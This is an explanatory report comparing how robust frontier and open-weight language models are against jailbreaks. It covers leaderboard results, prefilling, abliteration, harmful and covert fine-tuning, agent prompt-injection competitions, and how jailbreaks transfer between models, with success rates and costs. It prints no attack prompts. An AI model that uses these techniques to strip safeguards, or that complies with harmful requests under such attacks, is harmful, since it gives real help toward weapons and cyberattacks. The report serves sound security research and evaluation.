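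Gleave thinks wide margins suit biology better than cybersecurity. Few customers need detailed help with pathogens, but many pay for help with code, and malicious code can look much like ordinary systems software. Anthropic's experience supports this. After the reported jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, the company trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says Fable 5.1, released that September, blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

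### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, compares leading commercial models by attacking them in the same way. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some present the harmful request as part of another task, and others add false authority or disguise the text. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker chose.

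The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, and dropped it from that domain if it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on another 24 requests and then on the full 72, where they applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. An attempt succeeded only if the answer complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist.

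| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but none were for the other two models. This difference is striking because the attacks needed no adjustment for each model and no clever responses to refusals.

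The dollar figures are less precise than they look. Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found counts slight variations of one trick as separate jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak, screens candidates cheaply and gets no credit for near-duplicates. That cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Both methods assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

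Biology was the exception for both weaker models. The technical report found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

### What zero successes can show

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit, since there was no success to put a price on. If a random combination is a universal jailbreak with probability *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

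(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The formula strictly applies only to the 1,000 combinations chosen at random, since an expert picked the other 500. It gives a limit of 0.3%, so with 95% confidence, at most about three in 1,000 random combinations would be universal jailbreaks for these models. Counting all 1,500 tries would lower the limit to 0.2%.

That is a low rate, but 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the test can't rule out as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks built from the same 67 blocks. It does show that they are rare enough that finding one by random search would take many attempts. The expert's 500 failures are further evidence that they are rare, because the expert's choices worked far more often than random ones on the weaker models, but there is no simple way to calculate how much those failures lower the limit.

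The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they expect to work best against the strongest models. Gleave says a determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. FAR.AI has tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers before, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges, so Anthropic may have trained against some of the same techniques. That training would make Fable 5 more secure, but the model might then do worse against techniques that FAR.AI has never shown to Anthropic.

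The graders also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a sample. If they missed successes evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%, so some universal jailbreaks probably went uncounted. These misses matter more for Grok and Gemini, where successes were common. The final human review found no successful jailbreaks among 200 sampled responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

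### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which known or easily found combinations of these techniques should not reliably get a model to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already know how to stop, though passing doesn't certify that a model is secure.

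Timm and colleagues recommend checking the model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its inputs and outputs, and training it to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. They also recommend testing combinations of tricks, since a model that resists each one separately can still fail when an attacker combines them.

These methods are public, but they take time to adopt. The strongest safeguards in the test followed more than a year of work, with Anthropic first deploying its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI launching a layered system that July. Developers also vary in how willing they are to fix weaknesses. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap".

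The leaderboard's first version covers only closed models. According to Gleave, FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, but it has not yet settled on a fair standard for them.

### How effort changes the time needed

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared two models released six months apart. The first took the institute's team about ten minutes to jailbreak, and the second took more than seven hours. The team had broken every model it had tried.

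Davies attributes the improvement mostly to targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers. In a public attack competition that the institute helped run, more capable models were only slightly more robust. If greater capability were enough for models to recognise manipulation, the difference in robustness should have been much larger.

The differences between subjects support Davies's explanation. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The model was equally intelligent in both cases, but its developer had invested more in safeguards against the biological requests.

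The leaderboard shows the same pattern. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains. Gleave says companies started with biology because their early safety commitments focused on it, and because dangerous questions are easier to tell from ordinary ones there than in chemistry.

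Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on what the attackers already know. The ten-minute break used a public attack that the team had seen before. Blocking that one attack might have greatly increased the time without making the model much more robust in general. The institute's methods also improve as defences do, so times from different years aren't directly comparable.

### Why Fable 5 passed one test and failed hundreds of times in another

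FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports 620 successful jailbreaks of the same model. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from insults and misinformation to malware and child safety. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. Five AI judges from different companies checked each apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed.

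Each of Franco's successes was a harmful answer to one request. FAR.AI's test counted a technique only if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. Hundreds of tailor-made prompts can therefore succeed without any of them being a reusable method.

Franco also allowed the attacks that FAR.AI left out. The most successful method worked on 5.02% of requests. In it, the attacking model tried several prompts, kept the promising ones and rewrote them in response to Fable 5's answers. Rephrasing a request once with a persuasive argument worked on 0.42%, and fixed disguises such as codes and role-play templates succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts. Fixed attacks also mostly failed in FAR.AI's study.

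The subject of a request matters at least as much. Across the two methods Franco ran in full on all the models, 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5 succeeded. The rate was 0.28% for cybersecurity, which Fable 5's classifiers cover, and 21.7% for misinformation, which doesn't trigger rerouting. Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable". That is fair for many everyday harms, but the study doesn't show that an attacker could get Fable 5 to help with every step of building a weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack.

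Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 shows how refusals affect these rates. The same two methods succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, but it responded to 91% of the prompts, while Fable 5 responded to only 56%. Among prompts that got a response, the adaptive attack worked about equally often on both models, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco interprets the blank responses as refusals, though a classifier blocking the request could also produce them. Either way, the attacker gets no answer, so Fable 5's lower overall attack success rate is a real advantage, even if the answers it does give are no safer.

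Rerouting a request to Opus 4.8 reduces how much expert help an attacker can get, but it doesn't guarantee a refusal. On exploit development, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against Fable 5, so a rerouted request on that subject reaches a model that is easier to jailbreak.

Franco's rates could be too high for the finished product because the tests went through an API and did not model all the filters and monitoring of a complete service, which would stop some attacks. The rates could also be too low, since the judges saw only answers that an automated scorer had already flagged, and the count omits any successes the scorer missed.

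A newer version isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. Franco later ran the same two methods on Fable 5.1, and the success rate rose from 2.72% to 8.19%. Persuasion's success rate changed the most, rising from 0.42% to 7.63%. Franco used a newer attacking model for this round, which could explain part of the increase, but it wouldn't explain why the adaptive attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

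## What changes when an attacker has the weights?

A customer of a closed service can usually only send text and read the reply. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights also controls the software that runs it and the numbers inside it. An attacker can use that control in five ways, each of which defeats a safeguard that works only while the developer controls the model.

| What the attacker can do | Safeguard it defeats | Why the safeguard needed the developer's control |
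|---|---|---|
| Run the model without filters | Classifiers that check requests and answers | The classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers |
| Write the opening of the model's answer (prefilling) | Trained refusal, which usually comes in the first words | The developer's software keeps the user's text separate from the model's |
| Retrain the model (fine-tuning) | Trained refusal, and any gaps left in the model's knowledge | Only someone who can change the weights can undo what training put there |
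| Edit its internal workings (abliteration) | Trained refusal | Customers of a closed service can't reach the model's internals |
| Test in private, without limit | Monitoring, limits on use and account bans | The developer sees only requests that pass through its own service |

### Filters and repeated attempts

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in August 2026. The company said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 probably gets only the trained refusals. Losing the other protections can make a model much less safe, as DeepSeek's test of R1 with and without its risk controls showed.

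Private testing matters because a model that refuses a request once may still answer it if asked a hundred times. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested this at FAR.AI as a baseline for a larger experiment in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They sent each of 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 115 times without a jailbreak. An updated DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful, usable answer to 83% of the requests. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next refused much more consistently.

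### Prefilling

A language model chooses each fragment of text according to probabilities that depend on the request and on everything already in the answer:

P(next fragment | request, answer so far)

A model predicts the next token of an answer in the same way whether it or someone else wrote the answer so far. An attacker who runs the model can therefore write the first words of a helpful answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. This technique, which researchers call prefilling, takes very little code and leaves the weights unchanged.

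Prefilling works because text that begins as a set of instructions rarely turns into a refusal halfway through. A model might refuse a dangerous question 98% of the time, nearly always in its first sentence, and start to help the other 2% of the time. Prefilling makes every answer start like those 2%, and the model then usually carries on helping.

In their main experiment, Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models from six developers. An uncensored open-weight model wrote most of the openings, with five versions of each kind for every request. An attack counted as successful only if two AI judges both rated the answer as strong practical help.

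Among the large recent models, the best single kind of opening worked on 74% of requests for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the version of Qwen3-Next that answers without reasoning first. With all 23 kinds available, the attacks succeeded on nearly every request for nearly every model. The baseline allowed the same number of attempts, so repetition alone can't explain the higher success rate. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

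Opening with a generic phrase of agreement succeeded 20% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the most effective kind of opening. But the low success rate of some openings is little protection when an attacker can try every kind in private.

Some reasoning models were partial exceptions, because their reasoning gives them a chance to recover from a bad opening before they answer. When Struppek and colleagues put the openings into gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, all 23 kinds together succeeded on only 25% of requests. But a self-hosting user can also make the model skip its reasoning, which raised the success rate to at least 99%.

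Qwen3-Next Thinking, the reasoning version of Alibaba's model, was harder to jailbreak. The best generic opening worked on about 32% of requests, and all the generic openings together worked on 75%. An opening that imitated the model's own thinking about safety worked on 55%, and cutting the model's reasoning short afterward raised this to 84%.

Skipping the reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on a mathematics test, originally 96%, by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all of the openings. A tailored opening that kept the reasoning lowered the score by less than five points and still succeeded on 92% of the harmful requests. The researchers say they did little to refine it.

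Several models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successful attacks, which is right for a self-hosted model because the user can read everything it writes. A hosted service that hides the reasoning would show its user only the refusal.

The study is better evidence that refusals fail than that the answers would help anyone build a weapon. Most requests were general and needed little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The researchers expect that most answers were correct, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

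Several companies also offer prefilling through their APIs, but they can switch the feature off or run a classifier on whatever the model writes next, which they can't do once an attacker has downloaded the model.

### Why refusal is so easy to remove

Because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, an attacker only has to undo a later layer of behaviour.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and others compared models before and after safety training. The training had mainly changed the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of answers to harmful requests, and the two versions behaved much more alike later in an answer. Even models without safety training gave far fewer harmful answers when the researchers started those answers with a few words of refusal.

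Andy Arditi and others reported a similar result in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). A model internally represents text as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern across those numbers. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, the researchers found a direction closely tied to refusal. When they removed it, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, with little damage to its other abilities. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests.

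Abliteration applies this discovery by building the removal into the weights. The altered model needs no special prompt, and anyone can run it like any other model.

Later research, in 2025, by Tom Wollschläger and others found several directions that could each control refusal, rather than a single switch. That year, Jiachen Zhao and others also found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, so an attacker may suppress refusal in a model that still represents the request as harmful. These findings help explain why a crude edit can leave some refusals behind, but they don't make refusal hard to remove. It is more encouraging that gpt-oss-120b's reasoning resists bad openings, because this suggests that developers can train refusal to last beyond the first few words.

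Struppek and colleagues also tested abliterated versions of three models, sending each request five times without prefilling. The abliterated Qwen3-Next Thinking gave usable harmful answers to 78% of requests, the non-reasoning Qwen3-Next to 92% and gpt-oss-120b to 98%. These rates are close to those achieved by prefilling with every available opening.

Which method gave more detailed answers depended on the model. Another AI judge compared pairs of answers and preferred the prefilled ones 87% of the time for gpt-oss-120b, but preferred the abliterated version's answers 86% and 92% of the time for the two Qwen models. An attacker who has the weights can use whichever method works better on a given model.

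### Harmful fine-tuning

Prefilling and abliteration release abilities a model already has, while fine-tuning can also add new ones. Casper and colleagues give an example from image generation, where altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by accident. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on harmless data made models more willing to give harmful answers. If refusal is a small, late adjustment to the weights, any further adjustment can disturb it. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service should therefore test the safeguards afterward instead of relying on the original developer's results.

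According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Defences against tampering can only increase the amount needed, so it is important to measure how much fine-tuning and data it takes to remove a model's refusals.

### Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3

Anthropic estimated that cost for GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely on its own. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 has similar abilities, but anyone can download it.

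That was partly by design. Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out Anthropic's figures. Vonk is a blogger who usually argues in favour of running models locally.

| Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
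|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control of a program, in 100 tasks from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

The two models are too close on these tests to tell apart. If the ExploitBench attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of six successes in 410. On the second test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. That conclusion may be true, but a score of 4% on 100 tasks is weak evidence for it.

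Anthropic also let its researchers use the model freely. Over a day, one of them spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 against a local copy of a popular browser. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention. The computing for that session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Two successful sessions can't show how often the models would succeed, but they show that a skilled person can get serious results from them quickly.

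CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.3 made the American lead look larger. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American model, and was about four months behind on a combined measure of cyber ability. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a five-month-old model, whereas CAISI used the best American results it had. The two assessments largely agree, because an open-weight model four months behind the leaders should look roughly equal to a leading model from five months ago.

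Anthropic then tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated environment.

| Method | GLM-5.3 complied | Result for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A cover story that the attack was an authorised exercise | 64% | Claude refused |
| Prefilling | 92% | Anthropic's API doesn't allow it |
| Abliteration | 100% | Impossible without the weights |

Anthropic accurately states that these attacks did not succeed against Claude, but only the cover-story attack tests whether Claude refuses more reliably. The other two attacks failed because Anthropic controls the API and the weights.

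The abliteration took about 2,200 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run large models, and cost roughly $4,400. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% after it. Its performance on science questions did not fall. The widely repeated $1,200 figure is Anthropic's estimate for a team that has done this before and would need only about 600 GPU hours.

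Both figures exclude the cost of running the model, which needs data-centre hardware. Still, neither sum is much of an obstacle to a criminal group, and if one person pays for the removal and shares the altered model, others don't have to pay for it again. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor to its own models. Its analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk points out that the concern can be both genuine and convenient. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so an outside team with enough hardware can check the results for that model, but outsiders can't examine Claude in the same way.

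Anthropic's commercial interest is more of a concern for its wording than for its numbers. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". But GLM-5.3 refuses more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, so it has safeguards, and Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety work. If "meaningful" means able to stop someone who holds the weights, Struppek and colleagues' results suggest that no current open-weight model has meaningful safeguards. The 64% result for the cover story is a fairer criticism of Z.ai, because an attacker can use a cover story without touching the weights, and Claude resisted it.

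### When customers can fine-tune a closed model

Casper and colleagues note that several studies of harmful fine-tuning used the fine-tuning services that some developers of closed models offer customers. In one 2023 study, Qi and others removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. That is far cheaper than abliterating GLM-5.3, although GPT-3.5 Turbo was a much weaker model and OpenAI's service did the technical work.

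The developer can still impose checks that nobody can impose on a self-hosted copy. It can restrict fine-tuning to customers it has identified, or not offer it for its most capable models. It can inspect the examples before training and test the altered model before the customer uses it. Once the model is in use, the developer can keep running its ordinary classifiers on every request and answer, look for misuse in the logs, and delete the altered version if it finds any.

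Checks on fine-tuning can fail. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Danny Halawi and others taught GPT-4 a code through examples that looked harmless, then trained it on harmful material written in that code. The altered model followed coded harmful requests 99% of the time. Inspecting the training data did not reveal the problem, and safety tests in plain English also missed it because the model misbehaved only when addressed in code.

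Xander Davies and others described a more basic limit in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025). They trained models to convey forbidden answers through small variations in ordinary-looking replies. Each training example and reply was individually harmless, so no filter that checked them one at a time could catch the attack. A developer would have to look for patterns across a customer's whole activity, which is difficult but possible because that activity takes place on the developer's servers.

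### Why prompt tests give only a lower bound

CAISI called its prompt results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A prompt-based attack success rate is a lower bound for any open-weight model, provided the judges scored the answers correctly. Anthropic's abliteration of GLM-5.3 shows how far above that bound the real figure can be.

Fine-tuning can widen the gap by adding abilities. Evaluators can get a better estimate by removing the refusals, testing what the model can then do, and reporting what the removal cost. CAISI did not do this for GLM-5.2.

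Prompt tests come closer to measuring the full risk of a closed model than of an open-weight one, as long as the closed model's weights stay secure and customers can't retrain it.

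## Do jailbreaks found on one model work on others?

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, which researchers call transfer. Attackers can therefore develop a prompt on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, where nobody is watching, and then send it to a closed commercial model. In recent tests, such prompts worked well against some commercial models but rarely against Anthropic's.

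### The 2023 study

Until 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this. Their software used the weights of two families of small open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to search for strings of text that made the models comply when added to a harmful request. The researchers then added the same strings to 388 harmful requests and tested them on commercial models.

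| Model | Request alone | With one string | At least one of four strings worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM 2's figures are too high to compare directly with the others, because the researchers generated eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher rates for the two GPT models. Neither point changes the main result that attackers could jailbreak most of these models without access to their internals.

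Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released the paper and code in full, arguing that the method was simple and that any dedicated team would eventually have found it. They expected the exact strings to stop working, but noted on the project's website that the software could produce a virtually unlimited number of new ones.

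Later work suggests the worry about new strings was justified, at least for older models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used a refined version of the search on Vicuna and found a string that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 82% of the time. Success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were low.

### Transfer to newer models

More recently, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) started from a much stronger open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In *ContextualJailbreak*, they sent five closed models the 40 most harmful attacks they had found on it, without changing them.

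| Closed model | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only their best attacks, so an average jailbreak of gpt-oss-120b would probably work on GPT-5 less than 70% of the time. The difference between developers is still large. Of the 40 attacks, 28 worked on GPT-5, but only six or seven worked on each Claude model.

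*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found Anthropic's models among the hardest to attack this way, but differed in finding that OpenAI's were too. Its attacks, developed on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-14B, transferred best to several other open-weight models, less well to Google's models, and worst to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Attacks transfer more readily from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in hijacking AI agents through hidden instructions, then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet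 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness, shared by other models, to beat a well-defended model. A poorly defended model may be vulnerable to a simpler trick that better-trained models already resist. If so, improving the safeguards on open-weight models will make them more useful for practising attacks on closed models.

Some of the failures to transfer were probably due to chance, because many attacks also failed when the organisers replayed them on the model where they had first succeeded. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common. And hijacking an agent is different from getting a chatbot to answer a forbidden question. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier competition that included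 direct jailbreaks, also found that successful attacks on robust models transferred best.

The kind of jailbreak matters too. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, built 13 kinds on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replayed them on three open-weight models. Average success ranged from 4% to 43%. They also calculated a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = success rate on the new model ÷ success rate on the original model

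For three kinds of jailbreak, the average ratio was above 1, so the prompts worked better on models they weren't written for. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the original model is better defended. An attack with a high ratio isn't necessarily dangerous. The jailbreak with the highest ratio, 2.62, worked on the new models only 11% of the time.

### One jailbreak on 23 models

In September 2025, a researcher building a tool to generate examples of AI misbehaviour realised that the tool's prompt could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours. Within about three days, the researcher had confirmed that it worked without adjustment on three of four leading models.

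The researcher later tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researcher tested most models twice, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with it set high. An AI judge scored each answer, and only the highest score for harmful detail counted as a success.

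Without reasoning, the jailbreak worked on nearly every request to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. High reasoning cut the success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and from about 20% to zero for its successor, Kimi K3. In at least 86% of cases, K3's reasoning explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt.

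Reasoning did not help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more resistant with it, and the extra reasoning made its harmful answers more detailed. Reasoning also didn't help some earlier Grok models, though the researcher couldn't read Grok 4 Fast's reasoning to find out why. Reasoning made Gemini 3 and 3.1 safer, but the jailbreak still worked on them.

These results come from a single run of one jailbreak. Kimi K2.5's drop from 178 successes to 42 is far too large to be chance. K3's zero is less certain, because a true success rate of up to about 1.7% is compatible with no successes in 179 tries. K3 also has open weights, so someone who hosts it privately can turn off its reasoning, and the jailbreak worked 20% of the time with reasoning off.

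It is also hard to tell whether a model resists jailbreaks in general or was fixed to block this one. The researcher began reporting the jailbreak to developers in September 2025, before some of the tested models came out. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak that autumn, but Grok models resisted much better in later tests. Their developer may have fixed this weakness, though nobody has confirmed it.

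The researcher made this jailbreak through prompts alone, so attackers don't always need open weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argued that transfer from open models was a major danger because no method could produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models without access to a model's internals. That premise no longer holds, since FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 without such access. Some search methods still need a model's internals, but attackers can jailbreak many closed models without those methods.

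### Why the same prompt works on different models

Zou and colleagues suspected that their strings worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model to imitate another's answers is called distillation, and it may copy weaknesses along with abilities. But distillation can't be the whole explanation, because the strings also worked on PaLM 2 and Claude 1. Zou and colleagues suggested that language models may share weaknesses because they learn from similar text.

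Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the distillation explanation directly in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. In three experiments, they trained one open-weight model on another's answers to 52,000 instructions, all of them harmless. Afterward, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator were more likely to work on the model it had imitated.

This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed how similar the models were and measured the effect. It also suggests that the developer of a closed model can't prevent the problem just by watching for dangerous requests. But all the models were open-weight, and the largest one they imitated had 27 billion weights, so the effect might be weaker for a leading commercial model.

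Angell and colleagues also compared 20 models without retraining them. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. They measured how alike two models were by comparing these lists of neighbours:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

Jailbreaks transferred well between all of the most similar models. Some dissimilar models also shared jailbreaks, so similarity seems to make transfer likely without being necessary for it. The researchers measured similarity on harmless prompts so that similar refusal behavior wouldn't affect the results.

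This fits the idea that similar training data causes transfer, since models that learn from similar text may represent it similarly. But the study didn't vary the original training data, so it doesn't show that the data caused the transfer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that attacks on a model's text input can transfer to other models, while attacks on its internal representations fail to. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' result because two models can group the same prompts together while using different internal numbers for them. A prompt can then affect both models similarly, while an edit to one model's numbers does not carry over to the other.

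The evidence that similar refusal training causes transfer is weaker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. But such models probably share much more than refusal training.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained a model to jailbreak others through conversation. Its attack worked 57.8% of the time on the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% of the time on Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 4 refused 30.1% of the time under attack, up from 19.2% without it. The paper says the DeepSeek result might reflect shared safety-training data, but these figures don't show that such data contributes to transfer.

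A jailbreak can also transfer because it combines several tricks and different models are vulnerable to different ones. The researcher who tested 23 models removed parts of the jailbreak one at a time. Removing one part cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the jailbreak still worked 47% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training a model to resist one part may therefore stop the whole jailbreak on one developer's model but prevent only half of its successes on another's.

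### How classifiers reduce transfer

An attacker who practises on an open-weight model learns what gets past that model's refusals. A closed service may also have a safety classifier that the attacker has never been able to study, and the jailbreak has to get past both:

P(success) = P(prompt passes the classifier) × P(model complies, given that the prompt passed)

Suppose a jailbreak works on a closed model 70% of the time without a classifier. If a classifier stops 90% of such prompts, and the ones it misses are as effective as the rest, the success rate falls to 7%. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers for this reason. Distillation can help an attacker imitate the main model, but it doesn't copy a separate classifier.

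The test of 23 models offers some evidence that a filter can stop jailbreaks that work on another model. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 returned blocked responses to 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts without reasoning and to all 179 with it. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, which had no such filter, complied almost every time. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because these are different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every prompt without any sign of a filter, which suggests that training can be enough to stop a particular jailbreak.

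A classifier that an attacker hasn't studied can still fail. Grok's filters blocked 30% to 41% of the plain requests but none of the same requests inside the jailbreak. Zou and colleagues were sceptical of filters in general, because attackers had always defeated researchers' detectors for similar attacks on image-recognition systems. Anthropic's later bounty programmes suggest that this was too pessimistic for well-built classifiers, although experts have still found ways past some of them.

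Classifiers that anyone can download lose part of this advantage, because attackers can practise against them too. They also vary in how well they work. Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Meta's downloadable classifier, in front of a Llama and a Mistral model. It stopped anywhere from none to all of the attacks that had previously succeeded on Llama, depending on the kind of jailbreak.

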